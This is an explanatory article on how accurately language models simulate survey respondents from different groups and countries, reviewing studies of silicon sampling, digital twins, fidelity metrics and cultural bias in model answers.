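# How faithfully language models simulate people from other eras and cultures

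## What does it mean for a language model to stand in for a person?

Silicon sampling means using a language model to generate survey answers for simulated respondents. A researcher gives the model a description of a person (the persona), adds a question from a real questionnaire, and records the reply as if that person had given it. A few thousand personas produce a data set in the same format as an ordinary survey's, in days instead of months. Political scientists and psychologists use such data to try out questions before they pay for fieldwork. Companies sell it to clients who want to know how customers or voters will react, and Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling notes that some firms now put their questions to AI instead of to the public. The method also interests historians, who cannot survey people who have died.

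How far anyone should rely on a model's answers depends on what they are used for. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, distinguish exploring (checking the wording of a question, say), substituting for a human sample in a comparison, and forecasting how a population will respond to a new policy or product. They object that researchers often cite success at exploring as support for forecasting. Some of the team work for Artificial Societies, a London company in the synthetic research business.

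### How a text predictor answers a questionnaire

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After "Can you come", "home" is more likely than "bananas", but after "Can you eat", "bananas" is more likely. Software generates text by drawing one token from these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. The text used to train the model contains many people's opinions, often alongside signs of who those people are. A model that predicts such text well will have learned some of the connection between the two, even though nothing in the procedure is specific to opinions.

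A model with only this training is a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so a researcher has to write an opening that the answer would naturally follow, such as "In 2016, I voted for". Most models in use now have also had instruction tuning, later training that makes a base model follow requests. This often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the first model toward outputs that would score well. A researcher can simply tell a tuned model to answer as somebody else. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) warns that the tuning can also introduce its own biases.

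Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) give an example of a current prompt in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*. They tell OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that the year is 2020 and that a researcher from Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies has come to visit. A template then adds 14 facts about one real survey respondent, including age, home language, parents' education, job, religion and ethnicity. Next, they instruct the model to answer according to the persona and ask it questions, such as whether immigration has strengthened Singapore's cultural diversity. They created 30 simulated counterparts for each of the 2,012 respondents. In studies that cover many countries, the persona also includes a country label, which names the person's country.

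Some researchers tell the model to be the person, and others ask it to predict the person's answers. Some ask one question at a time, clearing the session after each, while others send the whole questionnaire at once. Of 75 preprints that Lam and colleagues reviewed, 66 asked questions one at a time and 17 sent them all at once, with eight doing both.

Researchers can get a model's answer in two ways. The usual way is to let the model write a reply, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the choice of words is. The other, which requires access to the model's probabilities, is to read off how likely each option is. Suppose that after "In 2016, I voted for" the tokens that mean Trump ("Trump", "Donald" and spelling variants) have a combined probability of 0.30, and the tokens that mean Clinton have 0.20. The remaining 0.50 is spread over other words, such as "the". The researcher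 ignores those words and calculates 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6, a 60% chance of a Trump vote. If the researcher then rounds every figure above 0.5 up to a definite vote, a thousand personas at 60% are all counted as Trump voters.

### The first silicon samples

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), published in *Political Analysis* in 2023, named the method and reported its first large test. The study used GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 is now several generations old, and its results are of historical interest.

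Argyle and colleagues argued that a language model has many biases, each corresponding to some group of people, and that the right opening text can bring out a particular one. Most discussion at the time treated a model's bias as a single overall tilt. They called the opening text a backstory and wrote it in the first person, with lines such as "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican" and similar lines for race, gender, income and age. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately the relations among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model match those in the various groups of a human population.

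A model trained on the internet contains a joint distribution of votes (V) and backstories (B), P(V, B) = P(V | B) × P(B). Its P(B), the mix of people behind the text, leans toward those who write online. Silicon sampling replaces that mix with backstories drawn from a nationally representative survey and uses the model only for P(V | B), the vote given the backstory. The method therefore works only if the model's P(V | B) is right. Better sampling can correct the number of elderly Texans in the data, but not a wrong prediction of how they vote.

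To judge whether a model is good enough, Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria:

1. Readers cannot tell the model's texts from human ones (a "social science Turing test").
2. Readers can infer from a text the main traits in its backstory (backward continuity).
3. The text follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content (forward continuity).
4. The relations among ideas, demographics and behavior match those in human data (pattern correspondence).

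They set no numerical threshold for any of these and asked for repeated evidence across data sets, measures and groups.

Their first study used a survey in which Americans listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. GPT-3 wrote corresponding lists based on the backstories of 2,107 respondents. The team then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists. They attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to a human, a difference that chance could easily produce. They also guessed the writer's party correctly far more often than the one in three expected by chance, though about seven percentage points less often for GPT-3's lists.

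The second study took its backstories from the American National Election Studies, long surveys of voters around each presidential election. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how each person voted.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Same vote as the matching person | Same vote, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
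| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

The shares are close, even for the 2020 election, which took place after GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. But the backstories included party and ideology. For strong partisans, the simulated vote matched the real one 97% of the time, roughly what anyone could achieve by knowing only the party. For independents in 2020, the match was little better than chance. GPT-3 also got the trend wrong. Its estimate of the Trump vote rose by four points between 2016 and 2020, while the vote in the survey fell by more than six. However, the 2020 backstories lacked two of the earlier items, state of residence and feelings about the flag.

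In the third study, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a mock interview containing a person's answers to eleven questions from the 2016 survey and had it supply the twelfth. They then measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). On average, the human and simulated values differed by only 0.026. They did not check individual answers in this study and said they did not expect them to match exactly.

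For American politics, an early base model reproduced group totals and many of the links between answers. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise on the same election surveys with a tuned model, ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, and found its answers too similar to one another.

### The surveys that serve as yardsticks

Testing a simulation requires real answers to compare it with, and most of these come from three surveys. The World Values Survey began in 1981 and has covered more than 120 societies in seven waves, with questions on religion, morality, values and politics. Interviewers usually visit respondents at home, and each national survey is meant to use a probability sample of adult residents, meaning that participants are selected at random. In a typical block of questions, respondents rate how justifiable divorce, tax evasion or euthanasia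 is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

The European Social Survey also draws probability samples. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, uses data from its eleventh round, covering 30 countries and 42 questions. Many of the questions use a scale from 0 to 10, such as whether most people can be trusted. Others offer five labeled answers, such as whether loyalty toward its leaders is what the country needs most. Simulations seldom reproduce the interview exactly. For example, some survey questions name the respondent's country, but *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) replaces the name with "your country", so the model must connect that phrase with the country label in the persona.

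The General Social Survey, which covers only the United States, is among the most widely used surveys in American social science. Researchers favor it for testing simulations of particular people because its core module touches on much of a person's outlook, including family, religion and confidence in institutions.

These surveys give stable country averages. When Wang split the human sample randomly in half, the country averages from the two halves correlated at 0.98. But all three surveys record only what people say. Kutzner and colleagues point out that clients usually want to predict what people will do, and that ticking a box is easier than buying a heat pump. They know of no study that tests silicon samples against behavior outside laboratory tasks and economic games.

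### What a simulation can match

The simplest way to compare simulated and human answers is to subtract the human mean from the simulated mean, which gives the error for that question or country. The sign of the error shows the direction of the bias, and the average of many errors with their signs removed is the mean absolute error. Half a point is a larger miss on a three-point scale than on a ten-point one, so researchers often divide the error by the human standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from their mean. Lam and colleagues' GPT-5.4 samples missed by an average of about 0.4 standard deviations over 27 questions.

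A model can match the average human answer exactly and still misrepresent how much people's answers vary. Suppose people split evenly across five options numbered 1 to 5, and a model answers 3 every time. Both means are 3, so the error in the mean is zero. But the human standard deviation is about 1.41 and the model's is 0, so the ratio of the model's standard deviation to the human one is 0, where a faithful simulation would score 1. A ratio below 1 indicates variance compression, meaning that simulated answers differ from one another less than real people's do.

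The ratio measures only the width of a distribution. To compare the whole shape, many studies use the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the answers in one distribution must move to match the other. In the example, a fifth of the answers must move from 3 to each of 1, 2, 4 and 5, while the remaining fifth stay at 3. The distance is (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.2 steps.

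The example also shows how a score can reward the wrong behavior. If the score measures how far each simulated answer is from a particular person's answer, the model that always answers 3 is off by 1.2 points on average. A model that reproduced the even split perfectly but assigned the answers at random would be off by 1.6, so the model with no variety would score better.

Comparisons between countries or groups raise the matter of order. The usual measure is the correlation:

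r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the human mean for country i, yᵢ the simulated one, and the bars mark averages over all countries. The value is 1 when the simulated means rise in a straight line with the human ones, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they fall in a straight line as the human ones rise. Take three invented countries and a ten-point question:

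| Country | Human mean | Model mean | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5.8 | +2.8 |
| B | 5 | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| C | 7 | 6.2 | −0.8 |

The correlation is 1, but the model's values for the countries span only 0.4 points, while the real values span 4, and the model's overall average is one point too high. The mean absolute error is 1.53. Guessing 5 for every country would have reduced the error to 1.33 but would not have ranked the countries. The model is therefore better for a researcher who wants a ranking, and the flat guess is better for one who wants levels, so a report that gives only the correlation or only the error can mislead either researcher. Aggregate recovery, the match between simulated and real group averages, has to cover both order and level.

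The same conflict arises when models rank people. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated South Koreans' ability to tell true from false claims about COVID-19. A version fine-tuned on 74 real respondents ranked the remaining respondents best, with a correlation of 0.37. A version that used only prompts had a lower correlation, 0.31, but a slightly smaller average error.

People's answers to different questions are also related to one another, and a simulation should reproduce those relationships. Suppose half of a population says yes to each of two questions, and the two answers are unrelated. If the same half of a model's simulated respondents says yes to both, the averages and the spread are right, but the simulation contains a faction that does not exist in the population. Correlations between questions, or Cramér's V, will reveal this error. Lam and colleagues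 drew a map for each sample, placing answers close together when the same respondents tended to choose them. The averages were moderately faithful, but the simulated maps bore little resemblance to the human one. Kutzner and colleagues hold that a simulation also fails if its answers are more consistent than people's. Human consistency can depend on question order. When people are asked about their satisfaction with life in general and with one part of it, their answers correlate at about 0.32 or 0.67, depending on which question comes first.

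The most demanding standard is individual recovery, the match between simulated answers and those of the particular people described. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, isolate it by splitting every answer into the average answer to that question and the person's departure from that average. Shuffling the simulated answers to a question among the respondents preserves their mean and spread but removes the match to individuals. Of 52 empirical papers they reviewed, only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, while 35 tested only averages and 11 tested distributions.

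A language model can't be expected to predict a person's answers perfectly, because people don't always give the same answers when asked the same questions again. The rate at which they do, called test-retest consistency, is a sensible ceiling for a simulation's accuracy. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) found it to be 79.5% after two weeks on General Social Survey questions. In *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a data set of some 2,000 Americans, it was 81.7% over 17 tasks. Accuracy should also be compared with a floor, the score from guessing without knowing anything about the individual. Choosing the most common answer for everyone scored 59.3% on the questions that Park and colleagues used, only about twenty points below people's own consistency. Without that comparison, a score given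 as a percentage of human consistency sounds better than it is. On the *Twin-2K-500* tasks, Ahn and colleagues found that guessing the average answer reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, while the language model, given a detailed persona for every participant, reached 89.0%.

They also rescored GPT-3's original answers on four attitude questions from the 2016 election survey. On a scale where 100 is exact agreement, GPT-3 scored 75.3, while predicting the average human answer for everyone scored 76.6. GPT-3's predictions accounted for about 11% of the variation in people's departures from the average, the highest figure in the four data sets they examined. Its answers varied almost exactly as much as people's did, with a ratio of 0.99, but it mostly assigned the differences to the wrong people.

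## How well do simulated respondents match living Americans?

Americans should be the easiest living population to simulate, because they wrote much of the text that language models learn from and pollsters have published detailed data on American opinion for decades. If a model misrepresents Americans, we have little reason to expect it to do better with people who appear less often in its training text.

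Bisbee and colleagues (2024) set an even easier test. They used one of the country's best-known election surveys, the American National Election Studies, and told the model which year it was. Both survey years, 2016 and 2020, fell before the end of its training data. The model was ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. Its personas were based on 7,530 survey respondents and included age, race, income, party and ideology. As each persona, the model rated 16 groups, such as Muslims, immigrants and conservatives, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers ran this 30 times per respondent and collected 3.6 million ratings.

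ChatGPT put the groups in roughly the right order of popularity, and every average rating fell within one standard deviation of the human one, though this is a lenient standard because a standard deviation here was about 20 points. The ratings varied too little, especially for racial and religious groups, yet simulated partisans were too extreme. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more, and conservatives less, than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans showed a similar pattern, with errors of 10 to 20 points. The simulated data therefore overstate how much Americans dislike one another.

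The simulation did worse at reproducing how opinions vary with people's traits, which is usually what political scientists want to know. They use regression to estimate how much an answer changes with one trait, such as age, when the others stay fixed. This estimate is the trait's coefficient. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48% differed significantly from those in the human data, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. A researcher using the simulated data would therefore have got the direction of a relationship wrong about 15% of the time.

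The narrow spread also makes simulated data a poor guide to how many people a real survey needs. The number needed to detect a difference grows with (standard deviation / difference)². Bisbee and colleagues measured how much the gap between partisans' feelings toward the two parties had grown since 2012. In the human data the increase was 7.8 points with a standard deviation of 31.4, and (31.4 / 7.8)² is about 16.2. ChatGPT's figures were 12.5 and 16.1, which give about 1.7. Someone relying on the simulated data would therefore conclude that 33 partisans were enough, when the survey would need nearly ten times as many. The results also shifted with small changes to the prompt, and the same prompt gave different results in April and July 2023 because OpenAI had updated the model in between.

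### Pew's test of digital twins

Newer models might have fixed these problems. In 2026 Pew Research Center tested the idea on its own panel, a standing group of US adults who regularly take its surveys. Pew built digital twins, which are simulated respondents based on particular people, by giving a language model each panelist's demographic profile and earlier answers and having it complete new questionnaires as that person (Wang, Shan and Ku, *Necessary for What?*, 2026). Pew could then compare the twins' answers with the panel's.

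*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that the twins estimated the public mood poorly. Republicans and Black adults were among the groups they represented worst. The results also changed with the choice of AI model, so the results a client gets from a synthetic poll depend partly on which model the vendor chose.

In a chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Pew found that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A pollster could tolerate a total that is a few points off, but reporting near-universal agreement when a sizable minority disagrees is much worse, because such minorities are often the reason for running a poll.

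Pew already had a view on the question, since it believes that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public. But it has long records on its panelists and no synthetic product to sell. Verasight has a more obvious commercial interest because it sells surveys of real people, though its figures are still useful for judging the size of the errors. In one test described in Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, simulated approval of Donald Trump was off by about four points, not much worse than a second human survey might be. The average error was roughly 15 points among Black and Hispanic respondents and reached 30 for some small subgroups.

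The model also misclassified about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving of him. If 55% of a sample disapproved, this error alone would shift the total by 11 points, so other errors must have partly offset it for the total to be only four points off. A total can be nearly accurate because large errors cancel, but they may not cancel on the next question.

Elections test synthetic polls against results that cannot have been in the training data. In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight compared synthetic polls with ordinary polling averages in 14 Senate races of November 2026. The root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 8.3 points for the synthetic polls and 6.4 for the averages. However, 14 races is a small sample, and the polling averages were not especially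 accurate either.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence for silicon sampling comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show a message, such as an argument for a carbon tax, to a randomly chosen half of the participants. The treatment effect is the difference between the two halves' average answers.

Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 such experiments, all on nationally representative samples of Americans. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the first version of their study, circulated in 2024 and covered 476 treatment effects and about 105,000 participants. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, answer as a range of Americans under each condition, then calculated the effects as the original researchers had. The predicted and real effects correlated at 0.85, which equaled or beat human forecasts. The correlation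 was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model had not simply memorized the results.

This is a much better result than anything in the tests of public opinion, and for an older model than most of them used. One reason is that a treatment effect is a difference, so errors common to both halves disappear. If the model's average is wrong by the same amount b with the message (T) and without it (C), then:

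(μ_T + b) − (μ_C + b) = μ_T − μ_C

Suppose real support for a tax rises from 40% to 46% after people read an argument for it, while simulated support rises from 60% to 66%. The simulation gets the 6-point effect right but overestimates support by 20 points. Calculating the effect also ignores which simulated person gave which answer and how much the answers vary.

The correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size, and GPT-4's tended to be too large. Besides, the text of a message often makes the likely direction of its effect obvious. GPT-4 did less well on megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments with the same aim. Knowing the direction of the effects is little help in ranking those treatments.

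None of these shortcuts works for reproducing a population. The model has to get the average answer to each question right, along with the spread of answers and the relationships between them. A questionnaire with 100 questions has 4,950 pairs of answers that may be related. A campaign could therefore reasonably use a model to choose which of ten messages to try on real people, but it would be a mistake to use the same simulation to estimate current support for the policy or to decide how many people to recruit.

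### Whether the simulated people resemble real ones

A model can match the totals on every survey question and still give individual respondents combinations of answers that no real person gives. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) introduces a measure of this problem. Kumagae works for Hakuhodo DY, a Japanese advertising group, and advertisers could use realistic simulated customers.

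They treated each respondent as a point whose position depends on the answers to 100 questions, so that people with similar opinions lie close together. For every real person, they found the distance to the nearest simulated one. They then took the 95th percentile of those distances, which only 5% of people exceed, and divided it by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbors:

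coverage gap = d₉₅(human to nearest simulated) / d₉₅(human to nearest other human)

A value near 1 means the simulated sample covers the population about as well as another human sample would. Higher values mean some real people have no close counterpart in the simulation.

The test used 2,594 Americans from the World Values Survey and 5,453 from the 2024 election survey. With each question, six language models received the simulated respondent's demographic traits and up to three of their earlier answers. Kumagae and Kaneko also simulated respondents without a language model. One method drew each answer independently from the real answers of people in the same demographic group, so it can easily produce someone who is devout on one question and an atheist on the next. Another method, called a Gaussian copula, also reproduced how strongly each pair of answers was related.

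| Source of simulated respondents | Gap, World Values Survey | Gap, 2024 election survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 1.35 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, which ignore every connection between opinions. The comparison somewhat favored the statistical methods, which had access to the answers of the people used for scoring. Most of the models were also small or cheap, and the two commercial ones ran at their lowest reasoning setting. Stronger models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning, or a full history of earlier answers brought some results close to those of independent draws or made them better, but no setting matched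 the copula.

The models went wrong in different ways. Llama's simulated respondents resembled typical people but not unusual ones. On the election survey, some of Qwen's gave combinations of answers unlike those of anyone in the human sample. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the proportions of answers to each question, all six models did better than drawing each answer independently. This suggests that the models capture something about which opinions go together, and that wrong totals on single questions caused much of the gap. The paper's title makes the models sound more accurate than its data show, since they did not fully match either the totals on single questions or the combinations of answers.

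### More information about each person

A few demographic traits don't determine most of a person's opinions, so a digital twin given hundreds of the person's earlier answers might predict them far better. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested this with people from the *Twin-2K-500* data set. Its team, which includes Tianyi Peng and Olivier Toubia of Columbia University, fixed the analysis in advance and ran 19 new studies on 1,784 participants and their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

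The answers of digital twins and the people they simulated correlated at only about 0.20 on average, which means the twins' answers account for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the differences between people. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people* reports that the twins were only slightly more accurate than a generic chatbot persona. In a September 2026 *Science News* article, *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) likewise reports that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the individuals behind them.

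The study's title refers to five distortions. Twins of different people were too alike. The twins also followed group stereotypes, represented some kinds of people better than others, had ideological biases, and were too rational. Their excessive rationality matters because behavioral research often studies human mistakes. According to the project page of Columbia DAPLab, the laboratory behind the work, richer descriptions of a person made the simulated answers more progressive. The page also says the twins captured some of the relative differences between people. That makes them more useful for finding who is likelier to favor a product than for predicting one customer's answer.

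Wang and colleagues obtained a similar result with a different method. They tested 14 models, from small open ones to GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, on an older wave of Pew's panel that asked about economic inequality. They also tested the 11 open models on a US survey about national identity. Every prompt contained eight of the respondent's real answers. Adding 15 facts about the same person, such as age, education and religion, did little to improve predictions of individual answers. It did improve estimates for the whole population, but with the open models, most of that gain remained when the facts came from someone else's census record.

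### Why studies disagree about group differences

Pew found that its twins exaggerated differences between groups. Wang and colleagues used data from the same panel and a similar mix of profiles and earlier answers, but found that simulated groups were too alike. Both findings can be right.

It is easy to confuse differences between groups with differences between people. The total variance of an answer (the square of its standard deviation) has two parts:

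total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages

A study can find both exaggerated group differences and compressed variance in the same simulated data. Suppose two equal groups of real respondents average 40 and 60 on a feeling thermometer, with a standard deviation of 25 within each group. The total variance is 625 within the groups plus 100 between them, or 725. If a model puts the averages at 30 and 70, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group, the total variance is 100 + 400 = 500. The gap between the groups has doubled, but the overall variance has fallen. Bisbee and colleagues found both effects. Their simulated partisans were further apart than real ones, but ratings as a whole varied less.

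The way a study collects answers matters as well. Suppose that a model knows the true share of each group that would say yes, but always gives the likelier answer when it speaks as one member of the group:

| Real share saying yes, group A | Real share, group B | Real gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 20 points | 100 points |
| 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0 points |

In the first row a modest difference becomes total opposition, while in the second it disappears and the answer looks universal. Real models are less rigid than this, but the tendency is strong. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to predict how 20 groups of Americans, divided by race, gender and ideology, answered 84 policy questions. When the model answered as one person at a time,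 20 times per group, the standard deviation was on average 0.423 lower than the human one. When it estimated the percentages for a whole group at once, the standard deviation was only 0.042 too high. The second method also gave more accurate group averages in 73% of cases. Some of the results may have been in the model's training data, since the survey came out before that data ended, but this applies equally to both methods.

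For their open models, Wang and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to each answer instead of having it choose one. This avoids the rounding in the table and may partly explain why they did not see the exaggeration Pew found. They also measured how well models preserved real differences between groups, counting only pairs whose real answers differed by at least five percentage points. That measure misses differences a model invents between groups that actually agree. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one demographic field at a time in the persona and found that models reacted to every field, including where the human data did not support an effect.

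How models misrepresent group differences also depends on the topic. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health to crime. The models understated group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On particular questions, they erased differences in access to services and other lived experience but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. Wang and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Their models preserved differences in savings and debts but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes toward government and inequality, especially between religious and ethnic groups. The two studies therefore don't support a simple rule about whether models distort opinions or circumstances more. Ratto also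 found that different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question, so a correction designed for one model could make another worse.

A simulation can reproduce the size of a real difference between groups for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues gave each simulated respondent the demographic profile of another panelist chosen at random, but kept the real person's earlier answers. If the models had relied on those answers, group differences should have appeared when the researchers sorted the simulated responses by the respondents' real traits. Instead, the differences appeared mainly when they sorted the responses by the borrowed profiles. So when a vendor shows that simulated Catholics and Protestants differ in a familiar way, the model may only be reacting to those two labels.

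Ratto found that, across the ten surveys, using the whole survey's average as every group's answer was more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. The models' errors were largest for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

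## How well do they reproduce people in other countries?

Pollsters can check a simulation of Americans against regular American surveys. Many other countries have far fewer surveys, so a simulation would be more useful there, but its mistakes would be harder to notice. Researchers have examined which people's answers a model's answers resemble when the prompt names no country, and how much naming a country moves the model's answers toward those of its people.

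### Answers when the prompt names no country

Psychologists use the term WEIRD for populations that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Most psychological research is on these populations, although they are unusual by world standards. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues tested whether language models also lean toward them. They asked OpenAI's GPT (the paper gives no version number) questions from the World Values Survey, each a thousand times, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations.

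GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, while those of Ethiopia and Pakistan were among the furthest. A second measure of similarity, how strongly a nation's average answers correlated with GPT's, fell with cultural distance from the United States (a correlation of −0.70 across 49 nations). It increased with national income per person (0.85) and the share of people online (0.69).

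The same tilt appeared in a test of reasoning style. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard because both belong to one category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because they are used together. GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. But GPT did not closely match even the nearest populations. When Atari and colleagues reduced all the survey answers to their main dimensions of variation, GPT was an outlier relative to every nation on two of the first twenty dimensions.

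In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar result when they tested one of the company's models on 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. The model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, though, its answers were far from those of Americans too. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

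*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 107 countries and territories. It used the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which turns answers to ten survey questions into two coordinates. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and gender equality.

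Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024), and all five leaned toward self-expression. On the other axis the models differed, with no trend over time. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20 on the map, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. For every model but GPT-3, the researchers averaged the results over ten wordings of the prompt. However, according to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), the early studies that found Western values in language models never formally tested whether such questionnaires measure those values reliably.

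Newer models still lean the same way. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) placed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on a version of the same map with 40 countries. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. The average country is only 0.40 units from the center of the map, so guessing the center every time would have been more accurate. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to answer as a typical human. Its answers fell in the Catholic European part of the map.

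The most detailed recent evidence covers Europe alone. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, counting one model at two reasoning settings. The list included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They asked each question 20 times, took the model's most frequent answer and compared it with the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries, using this score:

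similarity = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

On a question with 11 options, from 0 to 10, a person who answers 3 when the model answers 7 gets a similarity score of 1 − 4/11, or about 0.64. Swedes had the highest average similarity across questions and models, and Bulgarians had the lowest. The difference was 0.09, or about one step on an 11-option question.

People with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs also gave answers closer to the models', and Muslims were further away than any other social group in the study. *Implicit bias in digital health* similarly reports that models matched attitudes to health better among richer and more educated people and among internet users. Wightman and colleagues, however, found that the people who spent the most time online and those who spent the least both resembled the models more than average.

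Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 0.745, but it often chose the middle of the scale, which this kind of score rewards.

### Adding a country label

Naming a country in the prompt usually brings a model's average answers closer to that country's, but it can also push them too far. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. With no country in the prompt, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, the probability rose to 73.9%, and the model's explanation cited Russians' traditional family values. About 31% of Russians in the survey chose that answer, the same share as among Americans.

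Tao and colleagues tested the label on every country on their map. For GPT-4o, it cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and improved the match for 71% of countries and territories. The distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the distance to Finland, the smallest without the label, rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so GPT-4o simulated Finns better without it. The match also got much worse for Switzerland, Luxembourg and Taiwan.

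These tests gave the model almost no information about the respondent except the country. A silicon sample usually includes much more, and its advocates expect the extra facts to matter. Wang's 2026 experiment with the European Social Survey separates the effect of the country label from that of everything else.

### What the label contributes and what the other facts add

Wang sampled 685 people from each of 30 countries and had two open models from 2024, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answer 42 questions as each of those people. The full persona contained 20 facts, including education, income, marital status and political position. Wang then added and removed facts to see how the country averages changed. Each question has one correlation, between the 30 simulated country averages and the 30 real ones. The table shows the median of these correlations for Qwen when it was told to be the person.

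| Facts in the persona | Median correlation of country averages |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Gender, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| All 20 facts | 0.44 |
| All facts except country and region | 0.34 |

The country label alone did as well as any combination of facts. When Wang added details of politics, education, work and income to the short persona, the correlation fell. Two identical runs typically differ by about 0.06 on a question, so small gaps in the table could be noise, but the jump from −0.03 to 0.52 is far too large to be.

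The last row is higher than one might expect for a persona that names no country. However, the persona's other details give clues to the country, because national samples differ in their mix of education levels, jobs and family types. A simple classifier using only the text of those personas identified the right country 28.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance.

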